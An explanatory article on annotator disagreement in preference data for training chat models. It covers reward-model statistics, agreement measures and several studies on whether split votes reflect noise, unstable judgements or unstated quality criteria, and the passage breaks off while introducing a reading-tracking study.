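# Annotator Disagreement in Preference Data as Evidence of Unstated Quality Criteria

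## What is preference data, and what can a disagreement between annotators mean?

Preference data is a record of people's choices between responses from a language model. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, together called a preference pair, and says which response is better. Developers collect these choices in large numbers to train chat assistants, because many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as a fitting tone or the right amount of detail, are easier to recognise than to define.

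Annotators often disagree about the same pair. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that any two of the annotators behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, made the same choice about 73 percent of the time. When two annotators differ, one of them may have clicked the wrong button. They may also have judged by different criteria, meaning properties of a response that count for or against it, and perhaps nobody had written those criteria down. Developers need to distinguish these cases because removing errors improves the data, but removing real differences between people throws away information about what they want.

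### How developers collect preference pairs

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and screened them partly on how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. The screening apparently did not inflate agreement, since a second, unscreened group of annotators agreed with each other 77 percent of the time. Most of the prompts came from customers who had used the company's earlier models, so the annotators were mostly judging answers to other people's questions. Ouyang and colleagues asked the annotators to infer what each user wanted, and acknowledged that the annotators might be wrong.

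For each prompt, an annotator ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36.

The annotators also had written instructions. Those for the final evaluations called for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Examples of helpfulness included using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, and avoiding overly long or rambling answers. When these aims conflicted, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first, although OpenAI had put helpfulness first while collecting the training data. In borderline cases, annotators were to use their best judgement and ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. The instructions thus gave them criteria and a rough order of priority, but each annotator had to decide how much weight to give, say,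 clarity relative to completeness.

The answer format also limits what annotators can express. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint. The eight-point scale is a forced choice, meaning that annotators cannot answer "tie", "don't know" or "it depends". Developers commonly reduce graded answers to binary labels before training, so an annotator who barely leaned towards A and one who was certain of it get the same label.

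Most disagreements between annotators go unrecorded. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) usually collected one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. A single label can't show whether other annotators would have disagreed.

### From choices to a reward model

A reward model is a language model whose last layer, which normally predicts the next word, developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The number is a score for a response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links the scores to the annotators' choices:

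P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, exp is the exponential function, and P is the predicted probability that an annotator picks A. P depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when A scores one point higher, and 0.88 when A scores two points higher.

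Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, so a confident wrong prediction receives a far larger penalty than a hesitant one. If six annotators out of ten prefer A and all ten labels go into training, the total penalty for that pair is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

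Developers then use the scores to train the assistant. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the score when InstructGPT drifted far from its starting point, because a model trained too hard to raise its score can learn to give bad answers that score well.

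The formula has no term for the annotator. Each response has one underlying strength, and individual choices are noisy reflections of it. On this reading, a six-to-four split means only that A is slightly better and that the four votes against it are due to chance. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify the assumptions behind this reading, which are that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers recovers the true signal wherever annotators disagree. They think these assumptions hold reasonably well when one response is clearly better, but much less well when the question involves values.

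### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators make the same choice. Its weakness is that two people who pick at random between two responses will still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would match if they chose independently but each still used the labels at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

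Suppose two annotators judge 100 preference pairs and agree on 72. The responses appear in random order, and each annotator picks the left-hand one half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.44. If researchers instead code the same choices as "longer" and "shorter", and each annotator chose the longer response 80 times, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and kappa drops to 0.04 / 0.32, or about 0.13. Kappa drops because the calculation treats agreement from a shared habit as chance agreement, even when that habit is a criterion both annotators apply. A kappa for preference data therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers coded the choices.

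Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, to datasets in which not everyone judged every pair, and to graded scales, where "slightly better" versus "much better" is a smaller disagreement than opposite preferences. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Social scientists customarily rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between about 0.67 and 0.8. These thresholds come from content analysis, where coders apply a shared codebook and the results are not supposed to depend on who did the coding.

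These agreement rates depend on the pairs as well as on the people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with each other on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and on about 80 percent of the easiest, between a model's summary and a human one. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95 percent of the time. Discussion may have exposed oversights, or it may have led them to settle on common criteria. There is better evidence that some of the disagreement was noise. When the researchers used the majority choice of three annotators instead of a single label, agreement with their own choices rose from 72 to 77 percent. Some disagreement seems harder to remove. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier study of the same method, annotators differed significantly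 even when they understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent, especially on pairs of similar outputs.

### One pair, ten annotators

Suppose a user asks, "How do I get red wine out of a shirt?" Ten annotators must each choose between two accurate answers, with no option for a tie. The short answer says in two sentences to blot the stain and rinse it in cold water, then wash the shirt as usual. The long answer takes several paragraphs to give separate steps for fresh and dried stains and for cotton and silk, and to explain why hot water makes the stain worse. Six annotators choose the short answer and four choose the long one.

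When ten annotators split six to four between two responses, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators agree. This raw agreement of 47 percent is slightly lower than the 50 percent expected if each annotator chose by tossing a coin.

The disagreement may come from a mistake. An annotator might have misclicked, mixed up left and right, or skimmed the long answer and missed the part about silk. She would correct herself if she saw the pair again.

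An unstable judgement looks the same in the data, but the annotator has no settled opinion to return to. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of behavioural research in which people form preferences on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. An annotator who has just read five long answers might pick the short one today but not tomorrow. In the extreme case, she has no view at all, which survey researchers call a non-attitude, and answers only because the form requires it. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish disagreement from a tie, in which annotators are all indifferent between the two responses. Forcing a choice makes the problem worse, because without a "tie" button, ten indifferent people will split more or less at random. If each chooses as if by tossing a coin, they will split six to four, in one direction or the other, 41 percent of the time, more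 often than any other split.

The prompt may instead be ambiguous, since it leaves out the fabric and the age of the stain. Six annotators may have pictured a fresh spill on cotton while the other four pictured something worse, and each was right about the shirt they had in mind. In that case, the split would disappear if the user had included those details.

Annotators may also disagree because they interpret the word "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. An annotator who reads it as "actionable" therefore picks the short answer over the long one that someone looking for information would choose. The researchers treat this as a fault in the measuring instrument, to be repaired by asking a better question. They warn that consistent answers don't rule it out, since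 an annotator may answer the wrong question the same way every time.

The ten annotators may instead have understood "helpful" the same way and agreed that brevity and completeness both count, but weighed them differently. Xu and colleagues expect annotators to differ like this over accuracy, conciseness, empathy and tone. In one of their examples, from the public dataset MultiPref, the prompt is a request for five blue cocktails. One response starts with the first recipe, the other with a remark about how fun blue cocktails are, and two annotators chose opposite responses. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to stylistic taste, which is plausible, but a misclick by one annotator could have produced the same pair of labels.

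Last, some annotators may apply a criterion that the others don't. Say the four who chose the long answer liked it because it explains what hot water does to a stain, so the user can handle the next spill without asking. The other six never thought about this. Mathematically, this is only an extreme difference in weights, with one group's weight at zero. For developers it is a different problem, because they can estimate only the weights of criteria they have listed.

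More than one of these can be true of the same ten votes, and nothing stops the four from having four different reasons.

### What makes a criterion unstated

An unstated criterion is one that affects annotators' choices but appears in neither their instructions nor the training data. Each training example for a standard reward model contains a prompt, two responses and a choice, but not the annotator's reasons, so a criterion missing from the instructions usually isn't recorded anywhere.

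OpenAI's evaluation instructions listed overly long answers as a fault, so brevity was a stated criterion. Preparing the user for the next stain would have been an unstated one. The trade-off between brevity and completeness falls in between, because the instructions included both criteria but did not specify how much weight to give each.

Annotators could often have stated an unstated criterion if someone had asked. The annotator who liked the explanation of hot water would have typed as much into a comment box. Other criteria are hard to put into words even when someone does ask, as when one answer feels colder than the other and the annotator cannot point to the sentence responsible. Lambert traces the whole method to this difficulty, the "often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences". Even a criterion that has been written down can be hard to articulate. OpenAI's instructions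 included "clear language", yet few people could say exactly what makes them judge a paragraph clear. A developer can recover a criterion that is merely missing from the instructions by asking annotators, but has to infer one they cannot articulate from their choices, although they may well recognise it once someone else names it.

An unstated criterion also need not be a good one. Lambert lists known biases in preference data, including a tendency to judge a response by its opening and a preference for being flattered or agreed with. He notes that biases like this preference often fall outside the criteria people think to give annotators. They therefore count as unstated criteria, though hardly anyone would deliberately train a model on them.

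### From error to information

Researchers in language processing argued about annotator disagreement well before anyone trained chatbots on preferences. Their usual task was classification, in which annotators label each sentence or image and the agreed labels become the "gold standard" that a program should match. They treated low agreement as a sign of poor work, and responded by writing longer guidelines or taking a majority vote.

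*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes seven myths about annotation, including the belief that each item has a single correct label. In its experiments, crowd workers read medical sentences and said how two highlighted terms were related. They all agreed on a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over a sentence that said doctors ran short of antibiotics during the Second World War and people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus, because it only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. Disagreement therefore reflected how vague the sentence was. Longer guidelines removed the disagreement without improving the labels. One older rulebook told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the capital counted as locating her there. Annotators who follow that rule will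 agree on a label that is wrong on the most natural reading of the sentence.

Aroyo and Welty still treated some disagreement as a sign of careless work. They used the same data to identify workers who repeatedly disagreed with the crowd and did not agree with anyone else either, and reported that their measures were more than 90 percent effective. The split over the typhus sentence is evidence about the sentence, but their argument needs some adjustment for preference pairs, where a split like the one over the wine stain may instead be evidence about the annotators.

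*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the subject its current name. The term covers plausible variation between annotators who are doing their best and excludes errors such as lapses of attention. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the two views cannot both hold. She sorted existing methods into those that resolve variation, by voting or discarding contested items, and those that embrace it, by training on all the labels. She called distinguishing errors from plausible variation an important and largely overlooked challenge.

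Three years later Xu and colleagues, including Plank, went further and called variation a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, which developers should preserve as an expression of human pluralism. This claim about values doesn't help developers decide which disagreements are errors, and Xu and colleagues concede that doing so remains hard. More practically, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that sound labelling methods can reduce the noise, so that a larger share of the remaining disagreement is worth using.

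*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and concluded that annotation projects still mostly treat disagreement as noise to remove. The review is an interpretive reading by researchers with a clear stake in the debate, but the Bradley–Terry formula also treats disagreement as noise. The September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook still lists whether annotator disagreement is noise or a signal as an open problem.

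## What do annotators disagree about when they compare responses?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) believe their paper, *Diverging Preferences*, is the first study of why annotators disagree about ordinary chat responses. They used existing labels from two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. The publishers had released only the combined results, so Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes and released them. They also read a sample of the pairs on which annotators had disagreed.

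### Two datasets with the individual votes

MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs, and four annotators judged each one. Its 189 annotators came from Prolific, an online service that recruits research participants. They either said which response they preferred and whether it was significantly or slightly better, or called a tie.

HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs of responses, each rated by three to five annotators from a pool of roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States. Annotators read both responses and scored each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5, rather than choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues then subtracted one score from the other, counting a difference of 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. The original release had only about 10,000 pairs because its creators had dropped those with high disagreement, which are the most relevant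 pairs here.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "diverging preferences" for pairs on which annotators chose opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. A pair counts if three annotators slightly prefer A and the fourth significantly prefers B, but not if all four have only slight preferences, two each way. By this rule, annotators diverged on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions on 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

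Agreement was low in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues measured a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The weighting penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. On MultiPref's five-point scale, two annotators who significantly prefer opposite responses are four steps apart, so their disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-step disagreement.

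A pair counts as diverging if even one annotator dissents, so the rule is sensitive to slips. Suppose all four annotators significantly prefer A, but each has a 5 percent chance of recording the opposite by accident. At least one will do so on about 19 percent of such pairs (1 − 0.95⁴). We therefore can't treat the 39 percent as the share of pairs on which people really want different things. The pairs with a significant preference on each side are somewhat better evidence of real disagreement, but a slip can produce those too.

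### Ten causes in four classes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. They grouped these into four classes: underspecified prompts, response style, refusals and errors. A pair could have more than one cause. The table gives the share of diverging pairs with each of the six causes that don't involve refusals.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
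|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, broken output and other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The other four causes involve responses that decline to do what the user asked. Annotators disagreed over whether a model should refuse for safety reasons, whether it should say it can't do a task, and which of two refusals was better. Refusals are a much more common source of disagreement in MultiPref, where the shares for these causes range from 4 to 20 percent, than in HelpSteer2, where none exceeds 4 percent. The most likely reason is the choice of prompts, since MultiPref includes some from a dataset that Anthropic built to test whether models are harmless.

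Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotator error. They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence over 75 percent of disagreements. Building on this, they examine how reward models and LLM judges (language models that grade responses in place of people) handle pairs of responses that annotators disagree about.

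### Which causes point to an unstated criterion?

An individual predilection is not always an unstated criterion, and the ten causes differ a good deal in this respect.

Underspecified prompts are the clearest case of something else. One HelpSteer2 user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which is a piece of database software. One response introduced itself in character, as a robust and scalable server. The other showed the symbol after which a user would type a command, and waited. Each would suit somebody. The annotators had to guess whether this user wanted a character or a simulation, and if she had told them, they might well have agreed. The split points to a missing fact about the user, and adding a new quality criterion to the instructions would not supply it. (There may still be a criterion nearby. Some annotators may think that a model should ask when a request is unclear,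 while others would rather it guessed.)

Annotators often disagree about how complex a response should be because they imagine different readers. In MultiPref, a user who had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" asked for an explanation. One response presented the thought experiment as a criticism of the Copenhagen interpretation, and the other as a demonstration of the seemingly absurd consequences of quantum mechanics. The better response depends on how much physics the user knows. Annotators could all agree that an explanation should match the reader and still disagree about which response does so.

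The "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, not mistakes by annotators. In one example, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a number theory problem, and one response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. An annotator who doesn't know this could easily mistake the answer for a good one. Accuracy is one of the most obvious criteria, so a disagreement like this mostly shows which annotators noticed the mistake. Zhang and colleagues add that annotators may notice the same mistake but disagree about how much weight to give it.

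Verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, is harder to classify as a stated or unstated criterion. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words on the factors to consider, and another wrote 53 words that began by saying it depends on personal preference. Guidelines often mention length, as InstructGPT's did, but a warning against "overly long" answers leaves each annotator to decide how long is too long. So when annotators disagree about length, they usually disagree about an unstated threshold or trade-off, though the criterion itself may be written down.

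Format and aesthetic taste are better places to look for unwritten criteria. One prompt asked how hot pot differs between two Chinese cities, Chongqing and Chengdu. One response compared spiciness, broth and dipping sauces in turn, while the other gave each city its own heading. An annotator who preferred the first might be applying a definite rule, that an answer about differences should compare the two things point by point. Developers could write that rule down and test it. Taste will be harder to write down as a rule. Two models each wrote a recipe for refried beans in the style of *Jabberwocky*, Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and an annotator might have chosen one for its invented words, its rhythm or its usefulness as a recipe, without being able to say which.

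Annotators can disagree about a refusal for different reasons. One MultiPref prompt asked the model what concepts it would include if it were designing a video game whose objective was to overthrow the US government. One model refused, and the other called it a fascinating question. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues sort disagreements about safety by cause. Annotators may have misunderstood the task or carried it out badly, which calls for quality control. The wording of the policy may leave room for interpretation, which calls for a clearer policy. Or people may hold different views about what is safe, which calls for deliberation. A developer couldn't tell from the two video game responses which remedy to choose, because "refusal" describes how the responses differ but doesn't explain why the annotators disagreed.

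The same is true of most of the ten causes. "Verbosity" and "format" each name a way two responses can differ, but a criterion also has to specify which response is better and, ideally, why. A developer who knows that annotators disagreed about a list with headings still doesn't know whether headings are good, or when.

### Can a reader see why an annotator chose?

Zhang and colleagues assigned the causes themselves. To test how reliably they could do this, three of them independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Cohen's kappa, which counts "verbosity" against "verbosity and format" as a complete mismatch, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping answers, was 0.68 and 0.62, around the level at which social scientists begin to draw tentative conclusions. This agreement is respectable for such a task, but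 the three had studied the same examples and shared a list of causes. People can also agree on a label for a pair without knowing what the annotators were thinking.

Differences in length will show up in many disagreements that are about something else, because long responses nearly always contain something that short ones lack. The split over the two answers about the wine stain looks like a disagreement about verbosity. But if the four annotators who chose the long answer did so for its explanation of what hot water does, they would also have chosen a short answer with the same explanation.

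The causes also overlap, which makes this worse. Even without refusals, their shares in the table add up to 116 percent for MultiPref and 154 percent for HelpSteer2. If two responses differ in length and format, and one also contains an error, we can't tell from the votes which of these the annotators were responding to, or whether they all responded to the same one.

I would put most weight on a gap in the design that has nothing to do with the readers' skill.

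Zhang and colleagues applied their list only to pairs on which annotators disagreed, so we don't know how often unanimous pairs also differ in length or format. If 38 percent of the unanimous pairs in MultiPref also differed in length, verbosity would explain none of the disagreement in that dataset.

The list also has no entry for a misclick, a lapse of attention or a random choice. The only oversight it includes is missing an error in a response. Two responses to the same prompt almost always differ in some way, so a reader looking for a sensible cause will usually find one, even for votes that had none. The study shows that most disagreements have a possible explanation in the text, but it can't show that the explanation is correct, so its contrast between predilection and error is weaker than it sounds.

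The samples are also small. With 100 pairs, a share of 38 percent has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the difference between 38 percent in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2 may be due to chance.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

Another way to learn why annotators disagree is to ask them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which includes annotators' written explanations for 44 percent of its comparisons. One annotator preferred a response about parenting "for its measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. A reader working from a list of ten causes would have had trouble identifying those reasons. The dataset also has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, enough to compare the reasons of people on both sides of a split.

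Its creators took the unusual step of generating sets of responses that deliberately differed from one another, because language models tend to give similar answers when sampled repeatedly. Annotators can express a preference only between the responses in front of them. If every candidate has the same cautious tone, their comparisons won't show any disagreement about tone, however strongly they feel about it.

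Annotators' written reasons often go beyond the categories that developers provide. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 open-ended comments from people judging the safety of AI-generated images. The annotators repeatedly gave moral and emotional reasons that were missing from the fixed list of harms developers usually work from. They were judging images rather than comparing responses, but annotators probably have reasons outside the given categories in other tasks too. For OpenAI's CoVal dataset, about 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked responses and also proposed and rated their own criteria for what a good response should do or avoid.

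*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives grounds for caution about the reasons annotators give for their choices. Fifty annotators on Prolific chose the better response in each pair they saw, then explained the choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected response under a heading that said they had selected it. Annotators failed to notice 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

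Many annotators who didn't notice the swap then justified a choice they hadn't made. One had picked a response that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page instead presented the other response as the annotator's choice. That response wrongly said that Lucifer is itself a planet, but the annotator praised it as specific and accurate. Explanations that followed an undetected swap were no different in length or timing from genuine ones, so developers could not have used those measures to filter them out.

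Mistakes were easy to make in the experiment because annotators could no longer see the two responses side by side, and most people don't expect a form to show them false information. Some annotators who hadn't reported the swap still wrote reasons that fitted their original choice, so they evidently remembered something of what they had liked. The result shows that people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made, but not that they invent reasons when nobody has tricked them. Still, a comment such as "it was more accurate" can't prove that accuracy decided the vote, and some influences will never appear in comments. Wu cites a classic psychology experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and no one mentioned its position.

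### Seven annotators and sixty pairs of stories

A third approach is to have annotators judge several qualities separately and see which of those judgments match their overall choice. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) did this with short stories to find out whether readers prefer those by models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers had models write about 500 words from each of 20 premises and arranged the stories in 60 pairs. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, and 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The annotators did not know which model had written which story.

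Seven undergraduates in English and psychology, selected from 70 applicants, judged every pair. They said which story was better on each of five qualities (authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotion provocation and narrative complexity) and which they preferred overall. All six questions were forced choices. The annotators made 2,520 judgements and wrote 112 optional comments.

The annotators hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.070 across the six questions. On overall preference, two annotators made the same choice 51.9 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

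The researchers argue that this reflects different ways of judging stories. For each annotator, they fitted a logistic regression:

P(prefers the reasoning model's story) = σ(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₅x₅)

Each x records which story the annotator chose on one of the five qualities, and σ is the S-shaped function that the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn scores into probabilities. A large β means that the annotator's overall preference closely followed that quality. Annotators 1 and 3 relied relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while Annotators 4 and 7 gave substantial weight to most of the qualities. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's overall choices and the same annotator's choices on each quality. For six of the seven annotators, the best-matching quality had a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, whereas random answers would give a kappa near 0.

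These profiles are consistent with annotators applying the same criteria with different weights, but two things count against that as the main explanation. First, agreement was almost as poor on the individual qualities. Alpha was 0.037 for authenticity, 0.018 for narrative complexity, and only 0.186 for empathy, the highest. If the annotators had only weighted authenticity differently, they would still have agreed about which story was more authentic. They didn't, so most of the disagreement must have arisen before any weighting, either because the words meant different things to them or because the stories were too similar to tell apart.

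The other problem is that annotators may choose a favourite before they judge its qualities. An annotator who likes one story may then credit it with authenticity and empathy as well. Her answers would be consistent, and the regression would still produce weights, even if she had chosen more or less on a whim. The researchers acknowledge that forced choices may have turned indifference into preference. No one judged the same pair twice, so the study can't show whether the favourites were stable.

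Attention may also have varied. The researchers' checks found a steady pace throughout, but the fastest annotator took a median of 108 seconds per pair, which would require reading nearly 600 words a minute even with no time spent on the six questions. The researchers kept this annotator's votes because the person was a professional reader and removing the votes barely changed the overall results. The second reason doesn't rule out inattention, since random votes wouldn't have changed the results much either.

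They also cite three pairs on which all seven annotators agreed overall as a sign that people converged when one story was clearly better. Seven coin tosses all match about once in 64 attempts, so chance alone would produce about one such pair in 60, and finding three is at most suggestive.

The strongest sign of a real difference between the annotators is how often each chose the reasoning model's story. Annotator 7 chose it in 80 percent of pairs and Annotator 1 in 36.7 percent. Someone choosing at random would reach 80 percent in 60 pairs far less than once in 10,000 attempts. Annotator 7 didn't know which model had written which story, and so must have been responding to something in the stories themselves.

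The annotators' comments suggest what that was. Annotator 7 often explained a choice by saying that the story went deeper into its characters or set up a greater risk. Annotator 1 called rejected stories "convoluted", "very nonsensical" and "generally confusing", and Annotator 5 praised one story for being straightforward. Clarity was not among the five qualities on the form. The researchers selected these comments, and Wu's experiment is a reason not to take them at face value, but here they match a pattern in choices that the annotators made blind. Clarity is therefore a plausible unstated criterion that only some annotators applied.

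Comments can also reveal possible mistakes. On another pair, Annotator 5 wrote that story A was predictable and that story B felt truer to human psychology, but the recorded overall preference was for A. The annotator may have enjoyed the predictable story more, or may have clicked the wrong button.

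## How much of the disagreement is error or unstable judgement?

A split vote can reveal a hidden criterion only if the annotators' judgements are stable. If each annotator might have chosen the other response on another day, a six-to-four split needs no explanation beyond chance. This is the best reason to doubt that disagreement reveals hidden criteria, and it applies even when annotators are careful. Ghafouri and colleagues develop the argument from sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. They argue that developers should find out whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before worrying about how to combine them.

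Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types. One type is the non-attitude, an answer with no opinion behind it, which people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, when he found that people's answers to the same political questions often correlated only weakly from one survey to the next. Later researchers found that the spread of answers changes dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them little weight.

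A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms on the spot. People sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher score, which complicates the use of datasets like HelpSteer2, where researchers infer choices from scores. People also react differently to a 90 percent survival rate than to a 10 percent mortality rate. Constructed preferences still carry some information. An annotator who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it.

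Measurement artifacts come from the task itself, as when someone misunderstands the scale or reads the question differently than its writers intended. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators. That leaves genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and when the question is reworded, and fit the person's other views. Methods that preserve disagreement make the most sense for these preferences.

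### When annotators contradict themselves

To find out how common unstable answers are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who had judged nearly the same thing twice. They began with PRISM, a dataset in which people chat with language models and score the responses on a 100-point scale. Among 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person, 136 (20 percent) had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses, and a different response may deserve a different score. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were all the same, and the scores differed by 35 points on average.

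One annotator saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to imagine a criterion that could explain those scores. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These shares depend on the researchers' judgement of what people could have a view about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another. They also examined only cases in which the score had changed, so 57 percent is the share of non-attitudes among contradictions. The share among all annotations could be far lower.

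The constructed preferences are more interesting here. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. If they are right, both scores reflected real criteria, and a developer who had written down neither criterion could learn from the inconsistency.

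In PluriHarms, the second dataset, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings of similar prompts. For three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

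That person's ratings look unstable, but they may have had a reason to rate the two wordings differently. The average rating also fell, from 80 for the first request to 65 for the second. The second asks for maximum power output, which sounds a little more like engineering and less like sabotage. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the annotators may have noticed a difference that the researcher dismissed.

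### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The most quoted results of the study come from a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same annotator's ratings were grouped at random

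A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio, and those with low ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than those with high ratios. Filtering out the high-ratio annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, although the abstract describes it as a shift in mean ratings. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. They don't show how these counts yield 18.6 percent.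 Some of the effect may come from using any subset at all, since drawing from the inconsistent half also changed verdicts. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would have shown how much.

A larger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. The researchers expected a request for pupils' personal details to receive a higher rating than a question about how a school records grades. An annotator who rates them that way will have more variance within that theme than one who gives both prompts the same number. The filter may therefore remove people who make distinctions along with people who answer haphazardly. An annotator who rates everything on a theme near 100 will look consistent, which might partly explain why the consistent annotators were also the strict ones.

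The researchers' own statistical model is another reason not to sort people this way. Differences between themes account for about half of the variance in the ratio, while differences between annotators account for only about 11 percent. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost nothing.

Filtering shows that a majority verdict can depend on which annotators the developer keeps, which matters when only a few people judge each item. But it can't establish that the excluded people had no preferences, or that the remaining verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

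### Haste or hesitation?

If disagreement came mostly from carelessness, we would expect annotators who disagreed to have read less. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked reading by blurring the text so that people had to move the mouse over the words to see them. They recruited 300 people on Prolific, and three of them judged each of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.25.

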